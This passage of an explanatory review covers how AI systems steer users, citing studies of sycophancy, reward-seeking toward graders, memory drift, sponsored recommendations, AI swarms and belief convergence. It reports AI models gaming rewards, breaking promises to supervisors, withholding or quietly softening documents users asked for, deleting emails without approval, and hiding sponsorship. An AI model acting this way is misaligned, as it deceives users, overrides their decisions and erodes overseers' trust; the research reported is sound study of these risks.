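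In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar trade-off when they trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with nearly three times as much disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to be truthful.

### Training on the reactions of real users

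Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta AI would react to a message with a heart, which happened about once in a thousand messages. They added this prediction to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted it differently in each version of the chatbot, and randomly assigned users to the versions.

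| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. This confirms with real people that training can strengthen a habit nobody wanted because it is associated with approval. Few people would call the habit manipulation, though, and the 28% rise in hearts amounts to one extra heart in about 3,600 messages.

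The same thing can happen when users want working code. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes a programming model that learned from live use. The company discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

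A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had made several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

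Some expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model felt slightly off. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to check it, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to pass such a check. User approval would have been a poor check on Claude too, because some users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential.

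Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the incident doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Memory may have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a short profile of the user before a question made 14 models, on average, seven percentage points more likely to agree when they shouldn't. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

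Neither company's experience shows a model making its users easier to please, as the chatbot does in Maya's example. Flattery appeals to preferences people already have. The evidence that systems learn to change those preferences still comes from theory and simulations, partly because detecting such changes would require following the same users over a long period.

### Learning what the grader wants

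Training can also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a program that tests its code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

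When a grader rewards what developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's reward behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the models false beliefs in which the grader's and developers' preferences conflicted. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For another copy, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

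| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so the 9% is more revealing. The model kept its promise when it believed that honesty earned the reward, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result. The later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

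The results come from one training run, and the versions tested weren't the ones OpenAI released. The tasks were short, and training a model on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. The tasks also didn't involve influencing a user, so the experiment isn't evidence of manipulation. But a model that has learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards would presumably pursue users' approval too, if approval were the reward, even in ways its developers had asked it to avoid.

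### Do richer training signals remove the incentive?

One objection is that no major developer trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings alone. By 2025, OpenAI was also rewarding answers for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written rules for model behaviour. The GPT-4o incident partly supports this objection, since the trouble started when the main reward signal lost influence. Meta's version with a small weight on hearts was friendlier and only modestly less helpful, and it avoided the endless goodbyes. The raters in Community Alignment barely favoured agreement, so companies can reduce the bias by choosing their raters and questions carefully.

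But both companies were already using several signals when their models developed these habits. Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning agreement. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with instructions like these, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 37.9% after training with a neutral judge. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce it. Values picked at random had mixed effects.

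Richer signals work best against faults that a judge can see in a single reply, such as a false statement or an absurd compliment, and less well against influence that builds up over time. Maya's second alarming summary could be accurate, well written and exactly what she asked for. A judge would see a problem only if they knew what she was like before the first one.

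## What does greater system autonomy add?

Helen flies to Lisbon every spring. If she asks a chatbot about flights, it answers and waits for her next question, so it can influence her only through what she reads. An agent might remember that she hates early starts, suggest the trip unprompted when fares fall, search several sites and buy the ticket. Each of these abilities gives the agent another way to affect what she does, and some work without changing her mind about anything.

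| Ability | How it can influence the user | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Something the user once said shapes later answers and actions | Benchmarks, meaning standard tests run on models |
| Initiative | The system picks the subject and the moment | Human studies of how it feels to users; otherwise argument |
| Tool use | The system does something other than what the user asked | Benchmarks, reported incidents and one human experiment with a scripted assistant |
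| Delegated choice | The user never sees the options the system passed over | Benchmarks and argument |

The source of the influence also varies. A propagandist can use agents to influence strangers, and a company can shape how its own agent treats customers through default settings or contracts with sellers. An agent can also steer its user in ways nobody intended, because of something in its training or memory.

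### Memory that outlasts the conversation

An agent typically saves notes about its user as text. For each new request, the software finds the notes closest in meaning and adds them to the model's input. But a note can resemble a request without being relevant to it. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in such cases, using six models and four memory systems.

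One of their measures is *tool-call drift*, which occurs when a personal trait in memory changes the settings an agent uses for an unrelated task. For instance, a note that someone is impatient might lead the agent to skip the safety checks when it updates a company database. An AI judge rated the drift in 105 test tasks, and the researchers counted high ratings as failures. According to their summary, adding memory raised the average failure rate about tenfold, from 5.1% to over 50%. But their detailed results show an average of about 39% without memory and 61% to 76% with it, depending on the memory system. Memory clearly made drift more common, but the failure rate probably rose to between one and a half times and twice its earlier level.

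In the sycophancy test, the judge counted an answer as a failure if it echoed a belief stored in memory when the question called for an objective reply. The failure rate rose from 19.3% to between 37% and 45%. Both tests deliberately pair requests with memories that should not affect the answers, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use. The effect may also vary with the task. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that personalisation's effect on a model's independence depends on the role the model is playing.

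Some agents also choose what to save, which can turn a passing opinion into a standing rule. In one test in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user insisted that throwing things away is never right and recommended a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as the user's preference. In a new conversation, the user asked for a guide to help clients clear a cluttered room, without mentioning the method, and the agent recommended cataloguing every item using that method. If the clients had been real, the mistaken claim would have reached people who had never spoken to the agent.

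Mao and colleagues call this *persistent sycophancy*. They ran 1,600 such tasks on 16 models and two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. After the first conversation, they wiped everything except the agent's notes, then asked three neutral questions in a new conversation. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four faults: siding with the claim, using it in the reasoning, treating it as fact, and stretching it beyond its original scope. A run failed on a fault if any answer scored 3 or more for that fault, and the main measure is the average of the four failure rates.

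This average was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. Agents didn't save claims at random, but the gap was still 25 to 28 percentage points between runs of the same task, or runs of the same model and program. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as the user's settled philosophy.

Newer models failed much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four companies, the failure rate was still 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one. Telling the agent that the claim was wrong reduced failures only slightly. In tests on one model with Hermes-Agent, taking the claim back in conversation lowered the failure rate from 36.3% to 33.6%, and asking the agent to correct its notes lowered it to 30.3%.

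### When the user changes course

A long history with an assistant can also make it harder for people to reverse a decision. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing a senior employee's removal with each of six models. The executive then changed course and asked for a letter or announcement to carry out the new decision. In 73 of 270 runs, the model withheld it, usually by asking the executive to explain or reconsider. When five of the models received the request without the earlier conversation, they wrote the document every time.

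A good colleague might also ask whether someone is sure, but quietly changing the document is harder to defend. Of the 197 documents that the models did write, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, most of which softened the message. In another scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the email described the decision as only a pause or delay in the plan to go public.

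Yang tested what people do with such a document in an experiment with 360 Americans and a scripted assistant. Participants imagined investing $10,000 in a start-up and wrote to other potential investors in support of it. When the lead investor pulled money out, they all chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it instead wrote a letter suspending the investment. Three-quarters of the 60 sent that letter, including 11 who said at the end that they still intended to cancel.

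Those 11 are the clearest cases of influence without persuasion, because their actions changed but their stated intentions didn't. The other 34 may have been persuaded to favour a suspension, or may have adjusted their stated intention to match what they had sent. The money was imaginary, and investors with real money at stake might have read the letter more carefully.

Open resistance hindered people more than hidden resistance did, but they could see it and argue with it. When the assistant questioned the decision or asked permission to give advice, about 55% of people sent a letter, compared with 89% when it complied. These figures include 125 people whom Yang excluded from the main analysis because of recruitment problems.

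Sometimes people want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Yang also collected public accounts of AI use. In one, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer, who had asked for the rule, was delighted.

### Starting the conversation

A chatbot that only responds to users has few chances to influence them on subjects they don't raise, as the eight-week experiment on basic income showed. An agent that can start conversations can bring up those subjects itself, although people may switch it off if it interrupts them too often.

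Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose agents that use sensors, past events and predictions of a person's reactions to decide when to step in (*Combodied Agents*). If an older man misses a dose of medicine, the agent would try to work out whether he forgot, was confused or refused it. The aim is to support him, and the proposal includes consent and user control. But a system that can predict when a reminder will work could also predict when a sales offer will work. Ding and colleagues list dependence and manipulation among the risks of personal agents.

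The evidence from human studies is mostly about how people feel when an AI takes the initiative. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes an AI that offered to talk to people as they scrolled through a feed. They rated its initiative as acceptable, at 5.61 out of 7, and reported about as much control as people who started the chat themselves. The system waited until they had scrolled past about 20 items, and it changed nothing until they clicked. During the design work, two people had said that a more proactive version felt like "someone looking over my shoulder". In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study with 22 participants, some resisted when the chatbot led the conversation, and one deliberately took over choosing the topics.

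However, people can feel in control and still be influenced. Helen could welcome a message about falling fares and buy a ticket she wouldn't otherwise have bought. To measure that effect, researchers would need to randomly assign whether the agent or the user starts the conversation, then compare what people buy or believe.

### Acting through tools

An agent with tools can act before its user can object. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes how a security researcher at Meta told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox without it.

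How well approval requests work as a safeguard depends on what people check. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see, and that how closely they watch depends partly on trust, time and fatigue. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, adds that a supervisor may see only the final result when the important step happened much earlier. For example, a person who approves a booking checks the ticket but not the search that produced it.

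### How an agent could steer a booking

Suppose Helen asks her AI agent for "a reasonable flight" on 12 April. The cheapest costs £120. Another costs £230, and its airline pays the agent's company a 10% commission.

The company's interests can affect the result before the agent compares any fares. If the company has a contract with one booking site, the agent may search only there. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that users don't see this choice, even though it limits all their later options. The agent's questions can also steer the result. If it asks whether Helen would like to land before lunch, and only the sponsored flight does, an honest yes rules out the cheaper flight. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering, but in a synthetic test without human shoppers.

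The agent then has to choose between the flights it has found. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a choice between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The models' background instructions suggested but did not require favouring the sponsors. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. An agent that remembers Helen's job and address could use them to guess which group she belongs to.

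Helen might then receive this message: "I've found a direct flight on 12 April that lands at 11.40, for £230. Shall I book it?" The message is true, and she says yes. She still prefers cheap flights, so a survey of her opinions before and after would show no change. But she has paid £110 more than she needed to, and the agent's company has earned £23. The chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested used slanted descriptions to sell sponsored books, but an agent doesn't need slanted descriptions if the customer sees only one option.

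In another test by Wu and colleagues, the customer asked to book a particular flight and the model could mention a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight. But when models mentioned the alternative, they hid its sponsorship in about 65% of cases on average, and its price in about 21%.

These results come from a benchmark with no real purchases, and a company could instruct its agent differently. Real products have similar conflicts of interest, though that alone doesn't show that they mislead anyone. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent can buy products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. They also doubt that disclosure would be enough, because a customer may never see the options the agent rejected.

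A default can favour a company even without a contract. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a university class that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a panel of models from five companies. One model had to chair the panel and write the final answer, and Claude Code always chose Claude, though nobody had asked it to. This is only an anecdote, and the students may not have minded.

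### Groups of AI personas

Agents can also influence people who never chose to use one. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that work towards a shared goal. They define a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

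A swarm of 40 AI-run accounts could join a town's parents' group, gardening forum and football page and chat for months about everyday topics. The accounts could then begin to question, each in different words, whether the local election office counts votes accurately. No single comment would need to be persuasive, because readers may be swayed by how many of their neighbours seem to agree. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people are often influenced by what their peers appear to believe, and that a crowd's judgement is only useful if its members judge independently. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time, whereas a swarm could vary its wording and timing.

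*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Africa, finds that the components of fully autonomous swarms are emerging but that nobody has shown such swarms to be in wide use. It distinguishes them from AI personas that people direct. The accounts in the Zurich experiment on Reddit fit the latter category, since the researchers read the comments themselves. A well-made swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring.

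Earlier propaganda campaigns give some reason to doubt that swarms would have large effects. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits on cost and speed that held back such human operations. AI would help less with finding an audience, at least at first, and finding one was already the main obstacle for the propagandists OpenAI caught.

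Some propaganda may not need people to read it directly. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. It appears to be aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models. If the articles are included in training data, they could later reach people through a chatbot's answers. The network is evidence that propagandists are trying this, but not of how many people it has influenced.

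### An agent on the user's side

The abilities that let an agent steer its user could also help it protect that user. An agent acting in its user's interest could read the adverts, compare 200 flights and ignore a warning that only two seats remain. Across 7,000 shopping sessions, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that AI agents searched more widely than human shoppers and that a product's rank had less effect on whether they inspected it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product. Salvi and colleagues found no clear drop in how often people chose products with such labels.

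But agents have their own weaknesses. In the same tests, an "Overall Pick" tag made agents much more likely to choose a product, and a product's position on the page had large effects that differed between models. Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly when models did less reasoning, which may explain some of these differences. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that the prices, ratings and psychological nudges that influence people also substantially changed agents' choices.

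Sellers can also study an agent more closely than they could study Helen. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) notes that an advertiser can simulate an agent's responses almost exactly and keep adjusting an advert until it works. None of the 15 advertising platforms it surveyed had rules to protect an agent acting for a person. An agent may also reveal too much while it bargains. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a model shopped for a consumer using a written profile of their tastes and circumstances. A seller could infer almost exactly how much that consumer would pay from the conversation alone.

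Telling an agent to be loyal to customers isn't always enough to make it so. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A company that promises loyalty would therefore have to test what its agent books.

Loyal agents would also create a problem for businesses that depend on advertising. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) expects users to prefer agents that show no adverts, which would leave publishers without income from the pages those agents read. It suggests that publishers and agent companies could share advertising revenue, or that regulators could require agents to show publishers' adverts. Either solution would bring back some of the advertising that users hoped to avoid. An agent that users pay for directly would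 have less reason to favour sponsors, but people who can't afford one would have to rely on a sponsored one.

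## What happens to world views when many people consult the same few systems?

An AI system can serve most of its users well and still harm a society, because a slant that hardly matters to one person may reach millions in the same week. After Grok made remarks about "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A chatbot receives such instructions along with each user's message, so one edit can change what it tells everyone.

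A newspaper owner can also change overnight what many readers see, but those readers all get the same page, and rival papers can quote it. Chatbot users see only their own conversations, so a slight change of emphasis in the answers would be hard to spot.

An AI system can make people's views more alike without anyone tampering with it. Different chatbots may share a slant, AI help with writing may change what the writer thinks, and models may learn from people who have already learned from earlier models.

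Asking a rival chatbot doesn't necessarily provide a second opinion. *IssueBench* (2025) contains about 2.5 million prompts, made by combining 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models tested were closer to the views of Democratic voters in the United States than to those of Republican voters. That doesn't make the answers wrong, since either group of voters can be mistaken. The test didn't measure whether the models' writing changes what readers believe.

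### Writing help that changes the writer

Experiments with writing assistants provide the best evidence that writing a slanted text can shift the writer's own views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely as unassisted writers to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Their answers to a later survey also shifted towards the assistant's side.

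Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a follow-up by a team at Cornell University, published in March 2026. In two experiments, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't. This was true even of those who accepted none of the suggestions, so the shift doesn't seem to depend on people coming to believe what they have written. Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

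Velez and colleagues measured a similar change, about half a point, after an open conversation about basic income. Neither figure measures how long the change lasts.

Warnings didn't prevent the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, says the team told people before and after writing that the AI was biased, and "nothing helped". Warnings helped somewhat in the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where people sorted items into categories with help from a faulty AI. In two experiments, warned participants followed fewer of the AI's mistakes. In the third, warned participants still followed the mistakes while the AI was helping, but repeated them less when they worked alone.

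The kind of task may explain the difference. A sorting task has a right answer, and a wary person can look for it. But someone who knows that an assistant is biased against the death penalty still has to decide whether its point about the constitution is a good one.

### Does writing become more alike, or thinking?

AI can also change how people's opinions appear to others without changing the opinions themselves. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, then received an AI version to edit until it reflected their view. They edited it in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63%. About 10,000 other people then rated both versions without knowing which was which.

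These readers found the AI-assisted writers more alike on 22 of 29 attributes. Writers whose own paragraphs had sounded unsure came across as about 18 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while those who already sounded confident gained less than three points. The AI versions also made people's opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme. If people use such tools for much of their political writing, readers could come to think the public is more certain and more extreme than it is, even if no writer has changed their mind.

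Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, seem to report the opposite. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users of an AI model than among people who had no access to one. But Röttger's writers gave the model their position, or at least their reasons, before it wrote anything, whereas heavy users in this trial could leave the position to the model. Participants also chose how much to use the model, so those without a firm view may have relied on it more.

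A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that problem. They had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had been small and varied, but the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. The models could change an essay's argument even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. In the corrected version, the country was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

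Measures of similarity between texts should be interpreted with some caution. Researchers often convert texts into lists of numbers and compare those, but *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) criticises this method for being affected by text length.

Similar wording can also hide different ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 online contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Many such programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long liked to use 42, a reference to a comic novel. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026. The wording of the code also became more alike, but Burtch found no similar trend in how contestants approached the problems.

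Burtch attributes this to people leaving the dull choices to the AI and making the important ones themselves. Contestants also have a strong reason to be original because they are competing. Approaches were slightly more alike in contests with more AI-written code, which is a hint that ideas converged as well.

If Burtch is right, people who ask the same AI for ideas should end up with similar ones, and some evidence fits this. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model suggested similar ones to different people. Judgements can change too. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading AI conference, each of which had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to an AI. The reviews attributed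 to AI gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear and significant.

There is less evidence about convergence between cultures. Abdulhai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, in which AI suggestions moved people's writing towards Western styles. In the British experiment, AI help roughly quadrupled the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker. Both findings concern how people write, and neither shows that people in different countries have come to believe the same things.

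### Handing over a belief

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines *belief offloading* as using an outside source to form, maintain or revise a belief. This is different from leaving a task such as wording an email to a chatbot. The paper sets three conditions: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced, then reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so later and in other situations.

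Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. The newcomer starts shopping there regularly and gradually becomes, in their own eyes and other people's, a Waitrose sort of person. Months later a friend mentions that most of their group shops at Aldi, which is cheaper and would have suited the newcomer better. If the newcomer had instead asked the chatbot to compare supermarkets on price and quality, that would have been *delegation*, where the AI does the research and the person still decides.

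The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this happens. Its conditions also seem to fit a student who picks up a view from a persuasive teacher. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system generates and frames a claim instead of passing on a belief that someone holds, but good teachers also frame claims. A clearer difference is scale, since no teacher reaches a billion people. Guingrich and colleagues worry that people who rely on the same few systems will come to share beliefs they have never discussed with each other. They add that this effect could spread through friends and relatives even if only a minority of people offload their beliefs.

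### A small model of convergence

Suppose Ana rates her agreement with some proposal at 40 out of 100 and Ben rates his at 60. Both regularly ask the same chatbot about it. The chatbot's answer is equivalent to a rating of 70, and each time they ask, they move 10% of the way towards it. After one round Ana is at 43 and Ben at 61, so the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 18. Each round leaves 90% of the previous gap, so after ten rounds about 35% of the original gap remains (0.9^10), with Ana at 59.5 and Ben at 66.5.

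The 10% is invented, and the result depends heavily on the other assumptions.

| What happens in each round | Gap after ten rounds | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both move 10% towards the same answer | 7.0 points | 35% |
| The same, but each then drifts 10% of the way back to their original view | 11.7 points | 58% |
| The same, but each then drifts 85% of the way back | 19.7 points | 98% |
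| They use different chatbots, with answers at 45 and 55 | 13.5 points | 67% |
| The chatbot agrees with each of them and pushes them 10% further from 50 | 51.9 points | 259% |

How much people's views converge depends heavily on how quickly the AI's influence fades. In the contest with debaters, about 85% of the AI's effect had disappeared after ten months. If that much faded between rounds, giving everyone the same answer would hardly bring their views closer together. People who ask every day have less time to drift back, but even a drift of 10% per round would keep the gap between their views from ever falling below 53% of its original size.

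The last row matters because chatbots tend to agree with their users. A sycophantic system could push people's views apart while one with a fixed slant brought them closer, and a real chatbot may do both on different subjects. The eight-week experiment on basic income suggests a further correction, because most conversations never touched the subject. Such conversations would leave Ana's and Ben's views unchanged.

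### When models learn from the people they taught

In the small model, the chatbot's answer never changes, but in practice developers train new chatbots on text and ratings from people, some of whom got their opinions from earlier chatbots. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* examined one step of such a loop. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and when a biased AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

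*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that a feedback loop between chatbots and their users could fix a false belief in place. For example, a gardener might suspect that coffee grounds kill slugs and mention this to a chatbot. The chatbot learns from her and many others, and later tells her that coffee grounds kill slugs. She treats this as independent confirmation, although it is partly based on her own guess. She becomes more confident, the chatbot learns from her confidence, and the same evidence is counted again.

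In the mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps gathering evidence but also learns from the AI, which learns from everyone. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person's belief and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. The group settles on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, this happens if both values are just above 0.1. The double-counted confidence multiplies while new evidence adds up at a steady pace, so early errors eventually outweigh anything people learn later.

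Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks. Unlike the people in their model, real people talk to each other and check facts, and real AI systems can learn from sources other than human opinion. The researchers leave open how these factors would interact with the loop.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people discussing questions from r/ChangeMyView. Another copy played an expert that drew its opinions from the group. On all four questions, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. This shows how the process might look, but language models instructed to trust an expert may defer more easily than people do.

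The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from a public site offering ChatGPT's models. Over time, the moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages became less varied among users of GPT-4 but more varied among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers could test three dates when the site switched to a newer version, and by their main measure, variety turned downward at each one. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, though only two did so clearly. The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may also ask about a narrower range of subjects without their views becoming less varied.

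### Could people lose influence over their own culture?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the worry much further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could become unable to influence what happens to them even if no AI system seized power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to function. For example, a government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to keep those people educated and fairly content. That reason would weaken if the government's income came mainly from AI companies' profits.

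They argue that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear along with their community. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of a culture, a harmful idea could survive without human followers. They cite an early and mostly harmless case, "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

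Kulveit and colleagues think people might not manage to notice and stop this, because companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People interpret new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse them, so a society is unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious conflict.

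The Sydney case gives Jedlička some support, since companies now usually adjust their products to keep the character from appearing. But the problem was easy to fix because it was embarrassing and nobody made money from it. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but a weaker reason to think that people would win the conflict. Some of the social forces Jedlička lists, such as attachment to AI systems and early choices that become hard to undo, could also speed up disempowerment. Neither side has measurements that would settle the matter.

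### When the shared answer is right

Convergence can be good. If Ana and Ben disagree about whether a vaccine causes autism, a chatbot that brings them both closer to the evidence helps them. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* also found that AI-written descriptions of people amplified or reversed participants' gender stereotypes, depending on whether the descriptions reinforced or challenged them.

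Corrections work less well on people who doubt the source. Participants in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* expected an automated fact checker to be right about 70% of the time. How much they still believed the misinformation after seeing its corrections depended strongly on which side they had started on.

Whether a shared source is better than many separate ones depends on how often it is right and whether its users make the same mistakes. Suppose five doctors judge each case independently and each is right 80% of the time. A majority of them will be right about 94% of the time, because three or more are seldom wrong about the same case. If all five repeat the answer of one AI system that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time. If the system is right 97% of the time, patients would do better with all five doctors following it. But in the other 3% of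 cases, all five would be wrong, with no colleague's different answer that might prompt them to look again.

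## What can developers do, and does it work?

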